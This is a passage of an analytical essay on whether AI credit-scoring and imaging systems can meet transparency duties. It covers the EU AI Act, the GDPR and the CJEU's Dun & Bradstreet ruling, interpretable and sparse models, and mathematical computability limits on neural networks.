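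Rudin suggests a reason why good readable models are common. With a limited set of past loans, many different models usually predict almost equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. This justifies looking for a readable model but does not guarantee that one exists for a particular task.

### Images, speech and open-ended text

The case is weakest where individual inputs mean nothing on their own. A bright pixel in an X-ray may belong to a bone, a tumour or the edge of the picture, depending on the pixels around it, so drawing a curve for each pixel would explain little. Sound recordings and text pose the same difficulty. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage in image recognition and that the choice of algorithm matters for speech. This limits how far readable models can help meet the AI Act's transparency duties, since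 the Act's high-risk uses include matching faces as well as scoring loan applicants.

Some researchers have therefore tried to make part of a deep network readable. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a value for each concept on a list chosen by people, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. For a loan file, the concepts could be "steady employment" and "falling income", and the last step could be a scorecard. A reader can check that step, but not how the network found "steady employment" in the documents. If the list omits something important, either the model loses accuracy or the missing information ends up hidden in its estimates of the other concepts.

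Rudin describes a related network that her group helped develop for recognising birds. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the network it was built from. Here too, a deep network computes the similarities, so a person can see which two heads the network matched but not why it rated them alike.

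For tabular data, *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network whose prediction is a sum of learned features with readable descriptions. The network was more accurate than the readable models on nearly all the datasets tested and roughly matched the opaque ones on several, though two common tree-based methods were slightly more accurate on one of them.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a model's computation readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on Python code, and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

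They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it while the rest of the network was held at its average activity. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

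The part of the model that closes quotations has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Reading such a circuit can reveal errors before they occur. One model decides how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

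Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Interpreting each circuit by hand took them about a day, even though the tasks were simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can make sense of many of the non-zero weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. There is still no readable language model that a bank could choose for assessing loan documents.

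### When a readable model becomes too large to read

A model with a readable form can still be too large or too irregular to read. A GAM with 300 inputs has 300 curves, plus 44,850 maps if it includes every pair. Rudin herself cites the finding that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. According to *BAM* (Koike, 2026), the maps that EBMs and similar models learn are also often too jagged for an expert to interpret or check against what is known about the subject. Koike restricts every map to a simple bell-like shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard GAMs without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs.

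Even a tiny model can mislead its reader when its inputs are correlated. Suppose a bank records each customer's debt at the start of the month, D₁, and at the end, D₂, and the two are nearly always equal. The formulas 2D₁, D₁ + D₂ and 5D₁ − 3D₂ then give nearly the same risk scores, but in the third, more debt at the end of the month lowers the score. An explanation based on that formula would describe the calculation accurately but mislead the applicant about what makes a borrower risky.

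Larger models have the same problem. Chang, Tan and colleagues found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) that equally accurate GAMs can learn different and even contradictory patterns. They also found that GAMs using only a few inputs can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly, so using fewer inputs is not always a safe fix. Rudin sees the variety of models as an advantage, because experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them. That works if the bank has such experts and they look at more than one version.

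Engineered inputs can hide the opaque part of a system. If one line of the scorecard reads "spending pattern: 3 points" and a neural network produced the pattern from thousands of card payments, a reader can trace the score only as far as that line.

Rudin points out that the explanation of a single refusal can be short even when the model is long. A bank could use a list of rules, each sufficient for refusal, such as "at least one recent late payment and a high share of late payments". Even if the list has hundreds of rules, the bank can justify a refusal by citing one that applies. That may not be enough to show the applicant how to get the loan next time, since other rules may apply to her too.

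### The choice of model under the AI Act

Article 13, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not name any type of model. A scorecard is an easy way to meet its transparency duty, but Article 13 refers to explanation capabilities and Article 14 to interpretation tools, which leaves room for models that people cannot read directly.

Rudin proposed two stricter rules, neither of which is in Article 13. The first would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The second, milder rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. This milder rule would suit credit scoring, where the measured accuracy gaps are often small and a bank could be asked to justify them.

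In *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Marco Almada doubts that requiring readable models would improve people's understanding much. He argues that EU law also allows for requiring organisations to disclose how they develop and use their systems, which would make it harder for them to manipulate explanations.

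## The case that the law asks for a meaningful explanation, not a complete trace

Many lawyers would let the bank keep its network without requiring a complete trace. They read the Act purposively, interpreting each duty in light of its purpose. On this reading, the loan officer needs enough information to decide whether to rely on the network's risk estimate of 70 percent, and the refused applicant needs enough to decide whether to contest it, but neither needs to see every multiplication that produced it.

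Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who writes that "the substance of other underlying legal rights often determines transparency's substance". Someone with a right to have errors corrected must be able to see the errors, and someone with a right not to suffer discrimination must be able to see which factors the decision used. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) compares machines with people. A customer who can demand reasons from a human decision-maker should keep that right when a machine takes over. The comparison also suggests an upper limit, since nobody expects a loan officer to trace all the brain activity behind a refusal.

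### What Articles 13 and 86 ask for

Article 13 only requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for its purpose. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2025) points out that the article concerns transparency towards deployers, not the people they make decisions about, and that it does not specify how much detail is required. Providers have to give deployers only part of what they document for the authorities.

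He distinguishes two kinds of interpretability. Broad interpretability means understanding how a system generally works and where it tends to fail. Narrow interpretability means understanding why the system produced a particular output, including what would have to change for the output to differ. He concludes that broad information can generally satisfy Article 13, but that some fields may also need readable models or explanations of single outputs. In the loan case, the software firm could tell the bank what type of network it uses, which loans it learned from and how accurate it is. The bank would then know how far to trust the scores in general, but not why this applicant got 70 percent.

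This result is convenient for providers. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project or contributed to it, although according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its contents. The Act's wording also gives some reason to doubt the result. Article 13 is about interpreting "a system's output", and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret that output correctly and override it. A loan officer who knows only that the system is right 80% of the time cannot tell whether a particular refusal is correct.

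Schnurr reads Article 86 as giving the applicant a right to learn what part the system played, but not why it produced its output. The bank could then tell her that it relied mainly on an automated score, that it refuses anyone above 50 percent and that an officer confirmed the result, without telling her that her debt raised the score. Article 86 can also be read more broadly, because it requires the bank to explain the main elements of the decision. If the score alone decided the refusal, that is hard to do without saying what produced the score.

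### The mathematicians' definitions compared with the Act

Both readings of Article 86 ask for much less than the definitions that Boche, Fono and Kutyniok start from.

| Source of the demand | Who receives the information | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematicians' algorithmic transparency | Legislators, operators, users and other affected people | The factors that determine the result |
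| The mathematicians' right to explanation | The affected person | "The entirety of relevant factors" and how they applied in the case |
| Article 13 | The deployer | Enough to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| Article 86 | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Explaining the main elements of a decision requires less than tracing the entirety of the relevant factors. The two requirements could be closer if "relevant" meant "relevant to contesting the decision". But the mathematical argument relies on a broader meaning, under which any influence from outside the problem breaches transparency, even the choice between two encodings of the same number.

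Both versions of the paper by Boche and colleagues rely on secondary sources for the law. The January 2024 preprint cites a European Parliament briefing for the AI Act, which the EU had not yet adopted. The March 2025 version cites a high-level summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, although the final text had been public for months. For their three definitions, both versions cite European Commission web pages rather than articles of the Act. But Boche and colleagues do not present the definitions as an interpretation of particular articles, and they accept that the definitions may miss nuances that matter in law and politics.

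Articles 13 and 86 do not require a guarantee covering every possible input. If they did, the paper's conclusion that digital computers may be unable to satisfy such requirements would follow. Article 86 concerns one decision about one person, which a computer made from inputs with finitely many digits. If a bank refuses an applicant whose calculated risk is 70 percent when the cut-off is 50, it can rerun the score with different rounding and show that the refusal stands, without having to prove anything about other applicants.

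The mathematicians also require the algorithm to be correct for every input. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Schnurr proposes that a system should be at least as accurate as the average human doing the same task, or as a conventional technical system if one is in common use and does better than people. His proposal is not settled law, but this comparison needs test results rather than a proof of computability.

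Part of the mathematical argument still matters for the law. A provider who knows that scores near the cut-off can differ between servers would arguably have to tell the bank, because the instructions for use must cover foreseeable circumstances that could lower the system's accuracy.

### The Court of Justice on a refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what people can demand when an automated credit score counts against them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that rated CK as not creditworthy enough.

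CK relied on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court found this insufficient. But Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the judgment, saying the agency had done enough, and CK sued again.

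The Viennese court hearing this second case asked an expert what the agency should have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. For a simple scorecard, the expert's list would amount to a complete trace. The court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

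The CJEU ruled that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough on its own. The judges also cited official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. Under the GDPR, then, a complete trace is not sufficient and may not be necessary.

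The CJEU based this result on the right's main purpose, which for fully automated decisions is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. They cannot do this effectively without understanding the reasons for it. For the same reason, companies owe an explanation however complex the computation is, and people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the court, adds that people must be able to understand how the system used the data.

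The judges suggested that it may be enough, for example, to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could do this for the toy network by rerunning it with different inputs. The applicant would have got the loan with a smaller debt, a longer stay at her address, or an income of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The bank does not need to attribute shares of the score, so it does not have to choose an attribution method. The impossibility theorems do not rule this out, because each rerun is a finite computation on stored numbers.

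The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal standard. An explanation from an imitation model, of the kind Rudin criticises, could therefore fail that standard. The Viennese court saw clear signs that the information CK received did not match the assessment behind the refusal. The information showed that she had very good credit standing, while the assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The CJEU held that, if this mismatch is confirmed, the agency must also explain the difference.

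A company that considers part of the information a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to data about other people, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Austria had a rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule because the interests must be weighed case by case.

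### From the GDPR to Article 86

The ruling settled a long argument about the GDPR, which Nannini reviewed in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024). Some scholars, including Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, found a right to an explanation in the requirement of meaningful information. Others, including Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, objected that the binding articles didn't contain the phrase "right to explanation" and that people could only demand general information about how a system works. The CJEU's wording goes beyond the view of Wachter and her colleagues because it covers both the mechanism and its result.

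However, the ruling interprets the GDPR, not the AI Act. The GDPR right at issue covers decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. The CJEU's earlier SCHUFA ruling, from December 2023, narrows this difference. Nannini reports that the court held that calculating someone's probability of paying is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on the result. A credit agency is therefore not exempt from the GDPR simply because a bank makes the final decision.

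Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. An applicant refused without human involvement would therefore probably rely on the GDPR, and the ruling would apply to her directly. If a loan officer considered the score before refusing her, she might need Article 86, and what she could demand is less certain.

There are good reasons to apply the same standard to her. Both laws use the word "meaningful", and both applicants need to know the reasons for a refusal before they can contest it. Brännström and colleagues propose one test for both provisions. An explanation is meaningful to someone in a given role if it answers the questions they legitimately need answered in that role. They present this as a requirement for how systems are built, not as legal doctrine. The wording of Article 86 partly supports a different standard, because it refers to the system's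 role, while the GDPR refers to the logic involved. Schnurr's narrow reading is based on this difference.

National authorities and courts must put these principles into practice. Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the country's trade association for financial service providers to draw attention to the right of access in credit scoring. A judgment from the EU's highest court does not by itself change what companies disclose, as CK found when the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce a judgment she had already won. Nannini cites the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's 2023 rulings in cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as another example of how difficult such rights are to enforce.

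### The objection that the bank chooses the explanation

The three ways the applicant could have got the loan also show a weakness of explanations. All three are true, and the bank can choose which to mention. It might mention her debt, which sounds reasonable, and leave out her recent change of address, because penalising that could lead to a complaint about discrimination against migrants. The explanation would be accurate and clear, but it would omit the factor she had most reason to contest.

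Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, make a similar general argument, distinguishing disclosure, which lets outsiders see the documents or data themselves, from communication, in which the organisation under scrutiny describes what it keeps hidden. Requirements to explain AI systems fall under communication. The organisation selects and shapes the account, and nobody outside checks whether it is accurate. Busuioc and colleagues fear that once such an account counts as transparency, companies can present further disclosure as unnecessary, and secrecy will grow.

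Their main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". A better-worded explanation would have done little for these families if nobody could compare it with the data.

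The CJEU considers a formula or a set of weights insufficient because a refused applicant may be unable to read it. Busuioc and colleagues accept that raw information can be harder to use, but reply that lawyers, journalists, researchers and campaign groups can examine it on behalf of the people affected, and that raw information offers fewer opportunities for manipulation. This is a reason to require disclosure in addition to an explanation, rather than in place of one. The CJEU's ruling does not forbid a company to provide its formula along with an intelligible explanation.

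Busuioc and colleagues criticized the draft Act, so their points do not automatically apply to the final version. The CJEU has since addressed part of their criticism under the GDPR by requiring companies to explain the principles they actually applied and by giving authorities and courts a way to see protected information. But the company still writes the first account, and the applicant has to suspect something is wrong before she asks anyone to check that account.

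Brännström and colleagues warn of empty compliance for a different reason. If people treat transparency as a property of the AI system alone, companies produce disclosures that serve no particular purpose. Explanation tools can also give satisfying answers that have no basis in how the decision was made. Brännström and colleagues studied a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, and point out that a rejected candidate who asks for the reasons is asking about a whole process, including the selection criteria and the competition. An organisation can answer truthfully only if the necessary information exists somewhere in that process and reaches the person who has to answer.

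In the loan case, the information needed for an explanation may not reach the bank. Suppose the software firm runs the network and sends the bank only the number 0.70. The firm could answer the applicant's question about her address by rerunning the score, but Article 86 places the duty to explain on the bank.

### Explanations for applicants or access for authorities

Trusted experts with a duty of confidentiality can check an explanation by inspecting the system in the public interest, while the company keeps its secrets from competitors. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, calls this "qualified transparency", an idea she traces to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. She argues that the AI Act largely adopts this model. The Act gives oversight bodies broad access to information about high-risk systems and provides for the expertise, impartiality and enforcement powers they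 need.

Secrecy can hide even systems that are easy to understand. A decision tree that fits on one page is a black box to an applicant if the bank refuses to show it to her. An authority with access could read the tree in minutes and could also find patterns that no single applicant would notice, such as a higher refusal rate for people who moved recently.

*When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) adds that information given to regulators helps them detect harm and assign responsibility, while the same information given to the market can help people game the system. For example, telling an applicant that a longer stay at her address would have got her the loan could encourage others to register at a relative's home. The risk depends on the factor disclosed, since an applicant who responds to an explanation by paying off debt becomes a safer borrower.

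Söderlund also sees several weaknesses. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so an authority may never examine a particular system unless something goes wrong. National authorities must supervise a very wide range of systems. Full legal access does not make a deep network understandable, so the authorities' experts face the same technical difficulties as everyone else. Nannini adds that resources and expertise differ between member states, which could make enforcement uneven.

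When an authority approves a scoring system, the applicant still gets no explanation, even though their own file may contain a mistake. For this reason, some scholars prefer layers of transparency to a choice between informing individuals and informing authorities. According to Nannini, Kaminski holds that the GDPR already works this way, giving individuals understandable information and giving regulators and outside experts deeper access. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets fits this pattern, since a court or authority sees the protected material and decides what to pass on.

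### What the text leaves open

Even on the purposive reading, a bank that wants to comply has to guess at parts of what the law requires. Article 13 does not specify whether a general description of a credit-scoring system is enough, or whether the provider must also make individual scores explainable. Schnurr recommends settling this separately for each field of use, through guidelines or standards.

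Article 86 does not define the "main elements" of a decision or specify how to identify them. The share attributed to the applicant's short stay at her address depends on the baseline, so the bank could list the short stay as a main element or leave it out, and defend either choice with correct arithmetic.

It is also unclear what happens if nobody can give a faithful explanation of a score. The Act requires providers to describe a system's explanation capabilities only "where applicable", which suggests some systems may have none. Under the GDPR, complexity does not excuse a failure to explain, and Nannini reports that Selbst and Powles concluded that it is unlawful for companies to use systems that cannot be explained. If courts read Article 86 the same way, a bank with such a system would have to stop using it for these decisions. On Schnurr's narrow reading, the bank could keep it and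 explain only what part the score played.

Article 86 does not set out a procedure for checking an explanation. An applicant could ask the bank to rerun her score as if she had lived at her address longer, but the article does not expressly require the bank to do so.

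## Do limits proved for exact real numbers apply to real computers?

The first disagreement is about the numbers that a computation starts from. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok prove their limits for inputs that a machine can read to any number of digits. Engineers reply that a bank's server receives a fixed string of bits. Each side is right about its own setting, so the question is which setting describes a refused loan or a medical scan.

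The impossibility results do not affect a network once training is over. The toy network's risk of 0.70 is computable, and Boche et al. (2025, Theorem 4.1) show that the output of any network made of computable parts is too. By Theorem 2.19, such a network has a transparent implementation. This applies even to the next-token probabilities of a language model with a hundred billion weights, provided the model contains no sharp switch such as an expert router.

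### A test that opaque networks pass and scorecards fail

The rule "approve at or above a threshold" fails the same test on the real numbers, and so does the four-line scorecard, which jumps at a debt of half of yearly income. The applicant can check the scorecard by hand, but it has no implementation that is both correct and transparent in the mathematicians' sense, while a network that nobody can read does have such an implementation.

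Boche and colleagues call the test a minimum requirement, so they can accept that an opaque network passes it. The scorecard's failure is harder for them to accept, because the clearest cases of transparency should meet any minimum requirement for it. If Article 13 contained this requirement, it would rule out almost every fixed cut-off on a continuous quantity, however well the bank explained the cut-off, and nothing in the article's wording suggests that. The test establishes whether a machine can follow a rule on every real number, which is a poor measure of whether a loan officer can interpret the output.

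Their best reply is that rounding does decide the outcome near the cut-off, even for a scorecard. How often this happens depends on the number format. Suppose a million applicants have risks spread evenly between 0 and 1. If rounding can shift a risk by up to 0.0000001, roughly the precision of 32-bit numbers, an average of 0.2 applicants will be close enough to the cut-off to be affected. If it can shift a risk by 0.002, as a 16-bit format can, the number is 4,000. The reply is therefore strong for low-precision systems but very weak for an ordinary scoring network.

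### From the real line to a grid

Most of the obstacles disappear under quantization, when all inputs lie on a fixed grid such as whole cents. Theorem 3.7 of Boche and colleagues shows that every classifier whose inputs are whole numbers within fixed limits is computable. Only finitely many inputs are possible, so a program can look up the right class for each one in a table.

By the same argument, every rule on a bounded grid is computable, including arbitrary ones. Someone could fill the table by tossing a coin for each possible applicant, and the result would still be a computable classifier whose output depends only on the input's value. We therefore cannot use computability on such a grid to distinguish reasoned decisions from arbitrary ones.

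Training also becomes easier, at least in theory. On the real numbers, no algorithm can recover every hidden network from samples. If the weights, inputs and outputs are whole numbers, Theorem 3.6 guarantees an algorithm that recovers the exact function of every network of a given layout, provided that someone picks suitable samples. This condition weakens the guarantee because the samples can encode the answer. For example, someone could number all the whole-number networks and pick an input equal to the hidden network's number, so that the algorithm would only have to read it. A bank's records of past loans are not chosen to encode a network in this way.

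For arbitrary samples, Boche and colleagues prove only that an algorithm can match the hidden network on those samples, again by trying networks one by one. The bank's network has 15,301 weights of 32 bits each, so the number of possible settings has about 147,000 digits, and no bank could train a network this way.

Getting from the real numbers to the grid is harder. For example, let f(x) be 1 when x ≥ 0 and 0 when x < 0, and let the grid be the whole numbers. The grid version rounds x to the nearest whole number and then applies f. For x = −0.3, it rounds to 0 and returns 1, but the correct answer is 0. f and its grid version disagree exactly when x lies between −0.5 and 0. A program that reports whether they agree must determine whether x is slightly below zero, which is the threshold problem again.

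Theorem 3.9 generalises this to any f that is not computable: no algorithm can tell for every input whether the grid version is faithful to the original. As printed, the theorem is too strong. For example, if f is 1 above 0.5 and 0 everywhere else, rounding switches from 0 to 1 at the same point, so the two versions always agree and a program can answer "faithful" every time. The result does hold for a single cut-off that does not coincide with a rounding point, so no checking method can work in general.

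Whether the limits matter in practice depends on whether the stored number approximates a continuous quantity. A bank records incomes in whole cents, which loses no precision because payslips are also in cents. If the rule is "at least €24,000", the program compares the income in cents with 2,400,000. Both are whole numbers, so the comparison is always correct.

The toy network can be handled just as exactly once its weights are fixed. The stored inputs and weights are fractions, and multiplication, addition and ReLU turn fractions into fractions. The risk is above 0.5 exactly when the final sum is above 0. A program that calculates with exact fractions can therefore determine which side of the cut-off any applicant falls on, so the theorems make nothing undecidable in the loan example. The program's answer can also be used to check the server's rounded result.

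A scan is different because a tumour has a width before anyone measures it. Suppose a hospital refers patients for surgery if a tumour is at least 10 millimetres across, and its software records widths in steps of 0.5 millimetres. The software records a tumour of 9.8 millimetres as 10 and recommends surgery, contrary to the rule. Finer steps make such errors smaller and rarer, but no program can certify for every patient that the recorded width and the real one fall on the same side of the limit. The error hardly matters medically here, but such errors matter more in image reconstruction, where a tiny change in the data can move a bright spot from one pixel to another.

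### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) found a limit for image reconstruction, which Boche and colleagues cite as a case where a suitable network exists but no algorithm can learn it from data. The limit applies to the general problem. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), which discusses this line of work, notes that an algorithm can compute an accurate and stable network under certain conditions. One example is reconstructing an image from a small number of Fourier measurements, the kind that magnetic resonance scanners take.

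The limit on achievable accuracy varies. *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) derives such limits for basis pursuit, the lasso and linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The algorithms it considers receive each input as a series of increasingly accurate approximations. For any whole number K above 2, there is a family of problems with the following limits.

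| Correct digits required | What an algorithm can achieve |
|---|---|
| K | No algorithm succeeds on every problem in the family |
| K − 1 | An algorithm exists, but no time limit holds for all the problems |
| K − 2 | A fast algorithm exists |

With K = 10, for example, eight digits are easy to compute but ten are impossible. Randomness does not help much, since no randomised algorithm that always finishes can guarantee K digits with probability above one half.

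These families are worst cases, and the outlook for imaging is better. For basis pursuit with a type of measurement common in science, Bastounis and colleagues show that the limit on accuracy is roughly as large as the mismatch δ allowed for noise. Fast algorithms can reach any coarser accuracy. No algorithm can therefore compute detail finer than the noise, but the standard guarantees for recovering an image from noisy measurements don't cover such detail anyway. Bastounis and colleagues use this to explain why such methods work so well in practice.

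The computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, relied on linear programs with inexact inputs. A limit proved for a whole family of problems does not rule out solving the particular ones someone needs and checking the answers.

### Why a machine cannot always flag its own errors

A system that fails on some inputs would be easier to accept if it warned of each failure. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide for every input whether a given solver has produced K correct digits. This holds even if the algorithm can consult an oracle, an imaginary helper that solves the original problem accurately. As with the extra answer "unsure", part of the reason is that "accurate enough" is also a sharp cut-off.

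The bank's program could still give a cautious warning by calculating each risk with a guaranteed error of at most 0.001 and sending everyone with a calculated risk between 0.499 and 0.501 to a loan officer. This program always finishes, and whenever it decides a case alone, its decision matches the network's exact output. However, the officer sees some applicants whom the program would have classified correctly. Rounding can still determine who falls just inside the 0.499 to 0.501 range, but the officer reviews their applications instead of the program refusing them.

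### Whether non-computability has caused a real failure

Nobody appears to have traced the failure of a deployed AI system to non-computability. The nearest thing is a test by Bastounis and colleagues of MATLAB, a widely used program for numerical work. They gave its linear programming command this problem:

minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1, with x₁, x₂ ≥ 0

For any small positive δ, the correct answer is (1, 0), because using x₂ gives a slightly larger objective value. The default method found this answer when δ was about 6 in 100 million. When δ was about 1.5 in 100 million, it returned the wrong corner, near (0, 1), an error of 1.4, and still reported success. The command's two other methods also returned wrong answers and reported success.

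This can be explained without non-computability. The number 1 − δ fits exactly into the 64-bit format, so a program using exact fractions would solve the problem at once. The likely explanation is that the solver stops when the value it is minimizing is close enough to the minimum, and at the wrong corner that value is only 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ above it.

The results for MATLAB's lasso command support this reading. At δ = 2⁻⁷, the default settings gave an error of 0.68, which a stricter tolerance removed. At 2⁻¹⁵, the command also had to be allowed to run longer, and it found the answer in 23 minutes. At 2⁻²⁰, it had produced nothing after 12 hours. At 2⁻²⁸, even the strict settings gave a wrong answer within a hundredth of a second, without a warning. According to the theory, when inputs are only approximations, no choice of settings could work for every problem of this kind.

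Bastounis and colleagues argue that such problems are not rare. They drew random problems in batches of 1,200, each with a single measurement, and increased the number of unknowns. When they drew the matrix entries uniformly from an interval, a standard solver got two digits right less often as the number of unknowns grew. The optimal solution puts all its weight on the unknown with the largest matrix entry, and when there are many entries, the largest two are almost equal, which makes the right one hard to identify. Hospital scanners reconstruct images from many measurements, so these failure rates do not carry over to them.

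Researchers regularly demonstrate a more ordinary kind of failure in neural networks, in which a very small change to the input changes the output. Anyone can show this by running the network on both inputs, and the network is still a computable function. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić show that accurate and stable networks exist for many simple classification problems, but that training ReLU networks of a fixed layout produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable. An unstable network still passes the transparency test, so proof of computability would not reveal the fault.

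### Analog machines as a remedy

Boche and colleagues look for a remedy in the Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine, an idealised analog computer that Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale introduced in 1989. It stores every real number exactly, does arithmetic without error, and can determine whether two numbers are equal. Each number has only one representation in the machine, so the choice of encoding cannot affect the result. Every function that a BSS machine can compute therefore has a transparent implementation in this model.

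A BSS machine can compare real numbers exactly, which a Turing machine cannot, so it computes the threshold function in one step. In the reconstruction problem with two pixels and one measurement, it compares the two matrix entries and puts all the brightness into the pixel with the larger entry, or into the first pixel if the entries are equal. Boche and colleagues report that BSS machines can solve basis pursuit for every real matrix, although the calculation may take impractically long.

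A BSS machine, however, cannot compute square roots. A program that stops has performed finitely many additions, multiplications and divisions, so on some interval of inputs its output is a ratio of two polynomials, p(x)/q(x). If this ratio equalled √x, then p² would equal x · q². But p² has an even degree and x · q² has an odd one, so this is impossible. BSS machines cannot compute logarithms or trigonometric functions either. The limit on square roots affects the square-root lasso, which minimises an expression containing a square root. BSS machines can solve the version in which the mismatch term is squared. In basis pursuit, the root appears only in the constraint, where squaring both sides removes it.

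Even in basis pursuit, the solution itself can contain a square root. Take three pixels and two measurements, with matrix rows (a, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for a positive a, both measurements equal to 1, and a permitted mismatch of 0.1. The first pixel of the only solution is

x₁ = (1 − 0.1/√(1 + a²))/a

A BSS machine can identify this value as the root of an equation, but it cannot output the number itself for every a. The claim that it "solves" basis pursuit is true only in the weaker sense of identifying the value.

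A Turing machine can thus compute square roots but not thresholds, while the reverse is true of a BSS machine. For the toy network, a BSS machine could determine the refusal but not calculate the 70 percent, because 1/(1 + e^−z) is not a ratio of polynomials. Whether the bank's system counts as transparent would then depend on the choice of idealised machine, which would be strange for a legal standard.

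Physical devices also have noise. An analog circuit accurate to one part in a thousand, or about 10 bits, could not reliably distinguish 1 from 1 + 2⁻²⁰, a difference of about one part in a million that an ordinary 64-bit number captures easily. Averaging many readings would improve the precision, but the circuit would then be working with a sequence of approximations, as a Turing machine does. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that essentially the same limits return in that case, and the impossibility results of Bastounis and colleagues explicitly cover BSS machines with approximate inputs. A scanner's data are measurements, which are always approximate, so the theoretical advantage does not apply to them.

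In *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (Cabrera, Hofmann et al., 2026), Boche and his colleagues still ask whether BSS machines could be a solution where digital computation is impossible. They accept that noise and integration with existing systems would remain challenges.

New hardware could remove forms of tracing that digital computers now offer. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) finds that the AI Act and other oversight frameworks are built on the assumption that "weights are static and loggable". Neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, can change their weights during use, and these changes are hard to record or reproduce. If a bank's chip learned from every applicant, the weights that produced a refusal might be gone by the time the applicant asked for an explanation, and nobody could replay the decision.

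Kashif and colleagues propose that such chips log the share of weights that change in a given period. If 200 out of a million weights changed, the log would show 0.0002. A sudden jump could reveal tampering or rapid learning, but no one could recover the earlier weights from the log.

Some brain-inspired chips avoid the problem. IBM's NorthPole, which Kashif and colleagues use as an example of efficient hardware, ran a language model with three billion weights stored as 4-bit whole numbers. It produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an Nvidia H100 GPU. An operator can save these weights as easily as those on a GPU, so a chip can save energy and still allow replay.

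### What would settle the point

A bank can settle the question for recorded data by recalculating a year's decisions with exact fractions and checking which ones, if any, change. Those are the applications for which rounding changed the outcome.

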